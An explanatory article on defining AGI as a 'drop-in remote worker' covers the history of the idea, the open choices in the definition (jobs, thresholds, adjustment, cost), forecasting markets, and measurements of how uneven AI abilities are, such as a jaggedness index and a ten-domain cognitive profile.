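# AGI Defined as a Drop-in Remote Worker, and Why Uneven AI Abilities Complicate the Test

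## What is a drop-in remote worker, and how did it become a definition of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive work. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad that range has to be and which people AI should be compared with. Under one common informal definition, which settles both questions, AGI has arrived when an AI system can replace most people who work through a computer, with no more adjustment than a new hire needs. Such a system is usually called a drop-in remote worker.

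An AI system is a "drop-in" remote worker if a company can put it to work without changing its processes or hiring an engineer to fit the software to the job. For example, an insurance company that needs another claims analyst could give the system an email address, access to the company chat, the programs its other analysts use, and a manager. The system would spend its first days reading the handbook and old case files, and would write to colleagues when the files were unclear. After a few weeks, the manager would send it cases and get them back finished.

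Lattice, which sells personnel software, was early to describe AI in the language of hiring. In 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, predicted "digital workers" in a LinkedIn post. According to Glasswings' blog post *Will Your AI Teammate Bring Bagels to Standup?* (2026), the public disliked the term so much that Lattice reportedly cancelled its AI employee features. The blog post suggests that the same announcement would barely attract notice now.

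A remote job is one that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to complete a task. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In Claude Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic launched in January 2026, Claude is the model and the rest is the harness. According to One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, Cowork gives Claude access to a user's files and applications, connects it to dozens of outside apps and, where no connection exists, lets it operate the mouse and keyboard directly. An employer who takes on an AI worker gets both the model and the harness, so any judgment of the worker applies to the two together.

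The last term, jaggedness, means that an AI system's abilities are uneven compared with the human pattern, far above people's at some tasks and below theirs at others. Jaggedness makes this practical-sounding definition of AGI hard to apply.

### From the human brain to the human co-worker

The idea of defining machine intelligence by the labour it could replace is older than the phrase "drop-in remote worker". METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces one early definition to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 about nanotechnology and international security. He described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can learn and apply general knowledge, and could be used at almost any stage of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions kept the last condition, that AI could replace human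 labour, but few kept its full scope, since factories and armies involve a great deal of physical work.

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson argued for general systems that people could teach to do a job, much like new hires, rather than a special machine for each occupation.

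OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires AGI to do better than people rather than match them, but only at "most" work, whereas Gubrud had required nearly all of it. The charter doesn't specify whether manual labour counts, or whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or the number of occupations.

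Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a plainer definition with a lower bar. The investor Reid Hoffman interviewed him at a summit of the venture firm Greylock, which Greylock's *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era* dates to August 2022. According to an outline of the recording, Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he equated AGI with a median human whom one could hire as a co-worker, able to do anything that one would be happy to have a remote co-worker do. The outline may not preserve his exact words, but the remote element fits the rest of the conversation. In the transcript that accompanies Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, Altman also praises work on agents that can use computers on a person's behalf.

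The version that reached a wide public was shorter and left out the word "remote". New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) quoted Altman as saying that AGI is "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", and cited "median human" as an example of his being tone-deaf. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* reported that critics also took offence, hearing a claim that AGI would effortlessly replace people of middling skill. It attributed the remark to a recent interview with the New Yorker, although Altman had been describing AGI this way since at least the Greylock summit.

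In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Daniel Miessler pointed out that a person of median IQ would not make a solid programmer, attorney or scientist, and guessed that by "median" Altman really meant someone with an IQ nearer 120. He cared most that one could train this co-worker to do anything. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, avoided the word "median" in an October 2023 interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *3 Ways Tomorrow's AI Will Differ From Today's Chatbots* (2023). She described a system that generalises across many domains and is "equivalent to human work". Within about five years, people at OpenAI had defined AGI as outperforming humans, as matching a median human, and as being equivalent to human work.

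People arguing online about how fast AI would advance also used the remote hire as a yardstick. A comment under *2022 was the year AGI arrived just don't call it that*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes someone who imagines an AI that is superhuman at every task. In that person's example, running the AI on hardware that costs $10 an hour is better than hiring a remote human. Altman's wording doesn't mention cost, though an employer would almost certainly consider it.

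### Aschenbrenner and "unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest early account of the drop-in remote worker. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024, he says because he sought outside feedback on a safety document that the company considered sensitive. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manuscript, and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore had a financial interest in the forecast, though that doesn't refute his argument.

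Aschenbrenner makes this argument in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Both had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times, or roughly 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and better algorithms added another 1 to 2. He compared the resulting gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a second jump in ability of similar size by the end of 2027.

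His best guess of five orders of magnitude is somewhat high by his own figures. Two trends that each add half an order of magnitude a year yield four orders in four years. If algorithms supplied two of the five, the other three would have to come from a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called a cluster of that size plausible, and a smaller one costing tens of billions very likely.

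More compute alone would produce only a better chatbot. Turning a chatbot into a worker depends on what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps so that a model can use abilities it already has. For example, a model does badly on a hard math problem if it must answer immediately, as a person would, but does far better if it first writes out its steps. Aschenbrenner considered this gain equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. He also cited METR's results on a set of agent tasks, where GPT-4's base model scored 5% and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Better training after the base stage, together with tools and scaffolding, raised the score to nearly 40%. These results are good evidence that a fixed base model can have a lot of unused ability. The forecast also required a great deal of ability to remain unused in 2024, which is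 a separate question.

He thought three handicaps kept the chatbots of 2024 from being remote workers. He called the first the onboarding problem. GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes into the job, who has not yet read the company's documents or talked to the team. He thought a model able to take in very long texts could absorb all that background at the start.

Another handicap was how long a model could work. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. At a human pace of 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes of thought. A working week would take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and several months would take millions. He suspected that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, so that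 they could make use of that many tokens. The last and most obvious handicap was that models could not yet use a computer as an employee does, with video calls, messages and office software.

With all three gone, he expected an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire" and can work alone for weeks to complete a large project. He expected firms to find it much easier to adopt than earlier models.

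The chapter uses two standards for AGI. In one passage, Aschenbrenner describes 2027 systems that can automate basically all cognitive jobs, which he explains as "all jobs that could be done remotely". In another, AGI is a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He connects the two by assuming that automated researchers would quickly overcome any remaining obstacles. If AI abilities followed the human pattern, the distinction would hardly matter, because a person who can do AI research can learn to process invoices. But a system with uneven abilities might be able to do AI research years before it can process invoices, or only afterward.

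Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, but he attributed most of its failings to hobbling and so expected them to disappear. This is the weakest part of his argument. Helen Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses it in a talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She describes his chart, a single line rising from preschooler to automated researcher, as the clearest example of someone expecting today's jaggedness to disappear. She argues that people who hope employers won't have to adapt to drop-in remote workers share this expectation, though she allows that it may prove right.

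Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, likewise objected that the essay's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself said his error bars were large. He thought that training data might run out, unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots, or the trends might break, but also that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

### Why the definition spread

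Much of the definition's appeal lies in what it lets people leave aside. A manager who judges a claims analyst looks at the claims, and need not settle whether the analyst is conscious or "truly" understands insurance. Philosophers can go on disputing those questions without holding up the verdict. Robotics drops out too, which suits a field whose recent progress has come mainly from models that work with text, code and images. Aschenbrenner conceded that robotics might take longer and did not make AGI wait for it. METR's overview adopts a similar limit, and takes AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. (An expert is a good deal more than Altman's median human, so agreement on the picture does not bring agreement on the bar.)

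The definition also names an economic effect that anyone who has had a colleague can picture. Other economic definitions are harder to picture, such as two that METR mentions, one requiring $100 billion in profits and the other requiring world output to grow by 10% a year. The co-worker was also a convenient image for a company with products to sell. In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same month he complained to Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and said he hoped that OpenAI's five levels of progress would be more specific, according to a summary of the interview in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

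However, restricting the definition to computer work leaves out physical work. Toner observes that over a few years people slid from defining AGI as AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do just about all the *cognitive* tasks, which she calls a huge difference. If AI automated only cognitive work, the result would be very jagged, since some industries consist largely of such work and others contain little of it.

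The line between cognitive and physical work is also less clear than the phrase "can be done remotely" suggests. Toner gives the example of an event planner, who can do most of the job on a screen but will probably do it worse without ever walking through the venue. Her husband, a chemist, once worked with a senior scientist who could have advised him on an experiment by video call. That would count as remote work, but the advice would have drawn on forty or fifty years of tinkering with equipment, and she finds it hard to imagine an AI system without that experience giving it well. The example shows that remote work can depend on skills gained through hands-on experience, though an AI system might be able to learn the same things from written records or video.

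A similar doubt arises because a remote employee also depends on colleagues being willing to help. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many people at the company connect their ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace chat program, but that their colleagues dislike it when someone's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with a task they would happily do if the person asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one office, and it concerns assistants acting for employees, not AI systems hired in their own right. Still, OpenAI's staff are presumably among the people most open to an AI co-worker.

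## What would a system have to do to meet the definition?

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" leaves six choices open: which jobs count, what share of them a system must be able to fill, which human it has to match, how much the employer may adjust, whether cost, speed and public availability matter, and whether the system is tested on a task, a project or a job held for years. Most people who use the phrase settle only two or three of these, so two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

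Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, has tried to settle more of the definition's open questions than most. He did this in the detailed rules for *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Someone eventually has to decide which bets won, so the wording must be more precise than it would need to be in an essay. Reeves chose Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker as the idea that best captured the spirit of the question, and then had to answer traders who asked what it meant.

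### Which jobs count

At its narrowest, the definition requires a system to do only the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is how Reeves reads Aschenbrenner in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025). At its widest, it requires a system to do every job that people can do remotely, in which case the number of such jobs matters.

In the best-known estimate, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, University of Chicago economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average and account for 46% of US wages, assuming the same hours in every occupation.

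The economists Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database that describes almost 1,000 occupations and draws on surveys of the people in them. In a typical occupation, about 25 workers had answered each question. Dingel and Neiman ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions. For instance, they excluded an occupation if its average worker used email less than once a month or spent most of the time on foot, or if handling objects, operating vehicles or dealing directly with the public was very important to the work. They then counted the Americans who worked in the remaining occupations.

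They call the result an upper bound because they screened out jobs only for things that clearly rule out working from home, and ignored things that make it difficult. For example, nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers pass, which seemed sensible in the spring of 2020, but removing them would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. Far fewer people actually worked from home before the pandemic. Hicks (2020), in *The number of people who can telework is higher than was estimated*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes that less than a quarter of full-time workers did so on an average day in 2018, typically for well under half their hours.

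The estimate has another flaw if it is used as a list of jobs for an AI system to fill, because a job that someone can do at home can't necessarily be done through a computer. The method counted childcare workers, couriers and photographers as able to work from home, but both economists rejected all three when they went through the occupations by hand. It also wrongly excluded travel agents and fundraisers. Its condition about dealing with the public was the only reason it excluded occupations with almost 9% of US employment, although some of that contact could presumably take place by phone or chat. These errors make the method a poor guide to whether a particular job belongs on the list, though the 37% is still a fair guide to how much of the economy is at stake.

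The method also treats each occupation as all or nothing. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, started from the same study but counted tasks rather than occupations. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. The two figures are close but cover different work. For example, Barnett's may include a nurse's paperwork even though Dingel and Neiman's excludes the nurse's job.

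Some jobs are mostly remote but occasionally require being there in person. Toner's event planner, for example, ought to walk the venue. If an occasional visit disqualifies a job, the definition also excludes a good deal of office work. If event planning still qualifies, an AI system must either do the job worse or have someone make the visit. Reeves avoids this problem by ignoring the visit. Under his wording, an employer's preference for a human because some of the work happens in person, "even if that's rare", does not show that the AI is worse, so only the planner's screen work counts.

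Setting aside in-person work doesn't help with Toner's other example, a senior scientist whose advice by video draws on decades in the lab, because the call has no in-person part. But people also do hands-on work badly over video. One reader of Toner's talk helped teach an electronics lab course over Zoom during the pandemic and found it nearly impossible. It seems fairest to count the scientist's advice as remote work, since a lab could get it by video today, and to compare the AI system with the scientist on the call rather than at the bench.

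### Jobs that change as AI improves

AI also changes which remote jobs exist. After ChatGPT's release, remote job postings fell by about 19% at companies with many jobs susceptible to AI, such as coding or routine writing, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Postings barely changed at companies with less susceptible jobs. The drop may have happened because AI took over the work, or only because employers expected it to.

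Suppose the insurance company gives its routine claims to an AI system and keeps human analysts for disputed ones. The analysts' job is now to negotiate with angry policyholders and their lawyers. If the test uses whatever remote jobs exist at the time, the system has to do that too, and its success with routine claims no longer counts. Employers will tend to leave people the work that AI does badly, so a system could improve for years without getting any closer to passing.

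The alternative is to fix the list of jobs in advance. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of "currently fully remote jobs". In the comments, Kokotajlo specified the base year by writing "remotable 2023 tasks".

A fixed list of 2023 jobs seems the better choice for a definition, because the result then depends on what the AI can do and not on how employers have rearranged their work around it. But the list gets harder to use as it ages. By 2035 few insurers will have a claims desk that works as it did in 2023, so someone would have to reconstruct one or guess. A system could also pass while millions of people are working remotely in jobs that nobody had in 2023.

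### How many jobs, and compared with whom

A 99% threshold is at the strict end of the range of definitions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and OpenAI's charter requires only "most" economically valuable work. People often talk as if the exact figure hardly matters. For example, a trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* described a drop-in remote worker as something that can do "over 50/90/99% of all remote jobs".

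If a system has to be able to do only 50% of remote jobs, it could fail at every job that involves managing people and still be AGI. If the threshold is 99%, failing at a small group of difficult jobs can keep it from qualifying. One commenter on *AI Timelines* gave the example of a software project that would take a reasonably skilled person a week. Such projects might make up less than 1% of remote jobs, but the commenter thought that jobs needing at least that much ability surely made up more, so an AI that couldn't do the project would miss the 99% threshold.

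The percentage also depends on what is counted. When readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to turn Alexander's forecast into a bet, one of them asked whether they were counting individual workers or types of job. A system that replaced every customer-service agent would cover many workers but only one type of job. Counting by wages, which is one way to read "economically valuable", would give more weight to lawyers and managers.

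Altman's median human is an odd standard for a hiring decision, because employers hire the best applicant they can get at the salary. A more natural comparison is with the person who now holds each job. This is still a demanding standard, because most people learn one or two jobs in a lifetime and nobody could do 90% of remote jobs. A system that matched the typical accountant at accounting, the typical lawyer at contracts, and typical workers in other remote jobs would have far more breadth than any person, even if it were no better than the typical worker at any single job.

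METR sets a still higher bar, expert level. Its overview also describes a Google DeepMind framework whose levels run from matching unskilled people to outperforming every skilled person. Reeves had earlier suggested the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country as the standard. In April 2025 he turned to the DeepMind framework instead, saying that it did a good job of defining AGI. He said that he and the traders just had to pick one of three thresholds, "competent, expert, or virtuoso", though most of the question depends on which one they pick.

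### How much adjustment "drop-in" allows

New employees need help too. Toner describes a colleague who manages her research centre's finances through a series of awkward university portals. Some of the written guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them. A human successor would need time to learn all this, but that would not mean the university had redesigned the job. A fair test would give an AI system the same documents, accounts and chance to ask questions. If the university first had to rebuild the portals or write down everything its staff know, the system would not be drop-in.

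One trader proposed criteria of this kind, obtained from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, for Reeves's question. The system would have to use ordinary workplace software with ordinary permissions and complete at least 90% of its assigned tasks with no more supervision than an average employee in the role. It would have to do this in at least three fields, such as customer support and data analysis. Reeves liked the list but wanted something simpler, such as whether bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI. That version no longer distinguishes a system that fits in on its own from one that employers find worth the effort of integrating.

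A commenter on a second market, Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, imagined companies writing a detailed file of example situations for each role and employing people to correct the files whenever the AI makes a mistake. The commenter expected a model to need much more feedback than a new employee, and voted no. This arrangement might save a company a lot of money, but the company would have to reorganise itself to use the AI.

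Others set the bar lower. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler was 85% sure that Claude Tag, a workplace product from Anthropic, had met what he considers the best definition of AGI, because people can install it and then treat it like a knowledge worker. He had been waiting for better technology, but decided that integration might have been the missing piece. A product can be easy to install and still do only some of the work, so his argument addresses how much adjustment a system requires, but not what share of the work it can do.

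In Alexander's definition, AGI arrives when AI is intelligent enough to do the jobs. He treats the time firms then need to onboard it, along with regulatory delay, as a separate "diffusion gap", and gives a 50% chance that this gap lasts less than ten years. He also suggests that AI might do much of the work of installing itself, so a company could sign a contract one day and the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. If so, the distinction between dropping in and redesigning would matter much less, because the employer would hardly notice the redesign.

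### Cost, speed and availability

Reeves's detailed conditions are most useful on cost and speed, which Altman's and Aschenbrenner's descriptions omit. An AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human at market rates doesn't count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, can count if it would "commonly make sense" to use it instead of hiring someone. Reeves admitted he didn't yet know where the threshold was.

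Reeves later tried to sharpen this using the economic idea of a Pareto frontier. In hiring, a worker is on the frontier if no one else does better work for the same pay or equally good work for less. Reeves wanted AI to cover almost all of the frontier, so that an employer could do better only by paying a fortune for a rare superstar or saving money with a barely literate worker. This is a better rule than a single price limit because employers want different things at different prices. He also excluded legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for preferring a human. This keeps the test on the quality of the work, but an employer who is legally liable for the AI's mistakes may see that liability as part of the price.

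Cost could easily change whether a system meets the definition. One commenter on *AI Timelines* assumed that human-level AI would come mainly from spending more on computing power and would cost 300 times as much to run as GPT-4, or roughly $200 for an hour's worth of work. Another person replied that the figure would be closer to $15, because developers would spend much of the extra money on longer training with more data rather than on a larger model. Many hourly wages fall between these estimates. The person who replied also said that AI companies would pay any price for an AI engineer that worked many times faster than a person.

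Neither Manifold question requires the system to be on sale. Reeves says only that he will err on the side of disbelieving a company's claims. The other question, set up by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, allows a system that a company uses only internally, if the public knows about it. Mowshowitz will defer to Aschenbrenner if Aschenbrenner gives a verdict, though one trader pointed out that Aschenbrenner has an incentive to confirm his own prediction. The commenter who imagined the role files also noticed that the question could refer to a demonstration, a service that anyone can rent, or the replacement of half of all knowledge workers. Years could pass between the demonstration and the replacement. Kokotajlo similarly guessed that AI would be able to do the work some time before it replaced the people doing it.

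Reeves warned people not to trade until he had finished the definition, but some did anyway. In November 2025, a moderator made his question the baseline for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, so bets there also depend partly on his wording.

### Tasks, projects and years on the job

People easily confuse jobs with tasks. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, but Kokotajlo's comment restates this as 99% of remote tasks. That is a lower bar if most jobs include something that AI can't do.

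A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, distinguished more carefully between doing tasks and doing a job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* takes tasks from the researcher's own work and forecasts when AI will do each of them well enough to use. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. ChatGPT Atlas transferred part of it to the first site but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026, even slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028, but added that success on the tasks would not mean losing the job by early 2029. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly distinguishes self-contained tasks, which need little background knowledge, from work in real settings.

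Completing projects is a harder requirement. Aschenbrenner describes an agent that works independently for weeks and returns with the work finished, and METR's definition includes projects that take months. An earlier version of Reeves's question required AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, but he didn't consider that enough, because a system might stay coherent for a few hours of conversation and still be unable to plan over weeks. He dropped the requirement after traders objected to it, one of whom argued that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI.

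A job held for years also requires learning. One trader on the 2026 question thought a system could replace a programmer on a particular body of code without learning from experience, so a drop-in remote worker need not be AGI. Another replied that a system able to do most remote jobs would very likely have to keep learning. The second trader is probably right about long-held jobs. An employer would be disappointed by a claims analyst who knew no more after three years than after three weeks, but might not mind this in a system that was replaced by a better model every year. Toner adds that some remote work depends on trust that takes a long time to build, as when an executive manages a video call full of people with conflicting goals or deals with the same suppliers year after year. Testing a system on such a job would also take years.

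### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 remote jobs, and an AI system counts as filling one if it does the job as well as the person who has it now. In this invented example, the system can fill 60 of the jobs as they stand, at or below the human wage. It can fill 25 more at that price once the employer rebuilds the workflow. It can fill another 10 without any rebuilding, but it costs more than a person would. It can't do the last 5 at all.

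| What the test allows | Jobs filled | AGI at "most"? | AGI at 90%? | AGI at 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuilding, human wage or less | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| No rebuilding, any cost | 70 | Yes | No | No |
| Rebuilding, human wage or less | 85 | Yes | No | No |
| Rebuilding, any cost | 95 | Yes | Yes | No |

The system counts as AGI on every row if the definition requires "most" jobs, and on none if it requires 99%. At 90%, it passes only if the test allows rebuilding and ignores cost. A system that needs both allowances is not much like the "drop-in" worker an employer would choose on price.

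Even when the threshold is "most," the result depends on whether the test counts jobs or wages. Say that the 60 easy jobs pay $50,000 a year, the next 25 pay $80,000, and the remaining 15 pay $150,000. A system that can fill only the 60 easy jobs as they stand fills most of the jobs but earns only 41% of the wages, so it fails a test that counts wages. If that test allows jobs to be rebuilt, the system can also fill the next 25, which raises its share to 69%, and it passes.

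If employers then give the system those 60 jobs and abolish the positions, 40 remote jobs remain, and the system can't fill any of them as they stand at the human wage. It still scores 60% on the list from the starting year but zero on the list of jobs that people now hold, even though the system hasn't changed.

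## How uneven are AI abilities, and is the unevenness shrinking?

The invented system in the example above does some remote jobs well and can't do others at all. Real AI systems are uneven even within a single job. Researchers first studied this by watching what happened when people relied on AI for a task it did badly. Later they began comparing AI systems with people across lists of abilities.

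### The experiment behind the phrase

The idea of a "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. Each consultant first did a practice task alone, then worked under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus a short course in writing prompts.

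About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average. (One Useful Thing, describing the 2023 version, reported 40%.) Weaker consultants gained more, with the bottom half on the practice task improving by 31% and the top half by 11%, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

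The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the course. On average, the two groups with AI scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without it. Yet graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand.

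The experiment shows that two tasks can look equally hard to an expert even though AI does one well and the other badly. It can't show how common tasks AI does badly are, because it included only one, which the researchers had revised and pretested to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. The loss also reflects how much people trusted a wrong answer, not just how bad the answer was. The model dates from the spring of 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier, so the result is best read as evidence about AI at that time.

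The phrase has outlasted the model. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a name for how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people find it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has spoken of "artificial jagged intelligence". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that language models were at once "a genius polymath" and "a confused and cognitively challenged grade schooler". His explanation was that developers can train a model by reward wherever a computer can check its answers, so the model's ability rises sharply around those subjects.

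### Putting a number on it

Telling whether unevenness is shrinking requires a way to measure it. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose one in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. (This is Dan Altman, not OpenAI's chief executive.) They note that AI abilities were uneven long before people called them jagged. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines needed little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. In 2020 GPT-3 could handle complex language but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

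The method starts from a list of abilities. The list might contain cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Practical skills are closest to what an employer wants to know, but lists of them get long. One European catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries.

The next step is to compare the system with people on each task. If x is the system's score on a task, μ the average human score and σ the standard deviation of human scores, the system's z-score is

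z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of +1 means that the system is one standard deviation above the human average, which is better than about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Some AI scores are so far above the human range that they would swamp everything else, so Morris and colleagues clip z at a limit C. With C = 3, any score above +3 counts as +3, and any score below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks:

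J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where zᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄ is their average. People are uneven too, and the method allows for this. A system with the same peaks and valleys as people has a J of 0, because its distance from the human average is the same on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

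| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top 3% of the competitors in mathematics and near the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so J fell by about 0.6.

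These figures don't establish that AI is becoming less jagged, and Morris and colleagues present them only as an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so a different pair of tests could easily give the opposite trend. The AIME also has a ceiling. A perfect score of 15 is a z-score of only +2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 there, but about 2.6 on the puzzles. Almost any large improvement would therefore have lowered J. The comparison groups differ too, since people who sit the AIME are far better at mathematics than the general public. Compared with ordinary adults, both versions of Gemini would rank higher in mathematics and probably look more jagged. Chance can also affect the scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for profiling AI systems against samples of people, warns that a system can produce wildly different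 results when it repeats the same complex task.

Even with a long and fair list of tasks, J would not measure how good a system is. J is 0 both for a system that is two standard deviations below people at everything and for one that is two standard deviations above them, though an employer would want to hire only the second.

J can also fall while the real gap widens. Suppose a system scores +2 in mathematics and −1 at keeping track of a long project, which gives a J of 1.5. A later version scores +6 and +0.5. The gap between its two abilities has grown from 3 to 5.5, but J falls to 1.25 because clipping reduces the +6 to +3. The weaker ability has also risen from below the human average to above it, which matters more for a claims desk. People who argue about jaggedness often confuse how uneven a system is with whether its weakest ability is good enough.

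### Ten abilities and one zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give a fuller profile in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for it with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on another, for instance, both tests probably draw on the same broad ability.

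One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a perfect score is 100%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
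| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **+30** |

The zero for long-term memory storage matters most for a remote worker. To score here, a system has to learn something new and retain it. The tasks include continuing to apply a user's corrections without a reminder, carrying out a previously learned procedure when someone names it, and recalling a story after a delay. A claims analyst without this ability would know a lot about insurance but remember nothing from the previous day's work.

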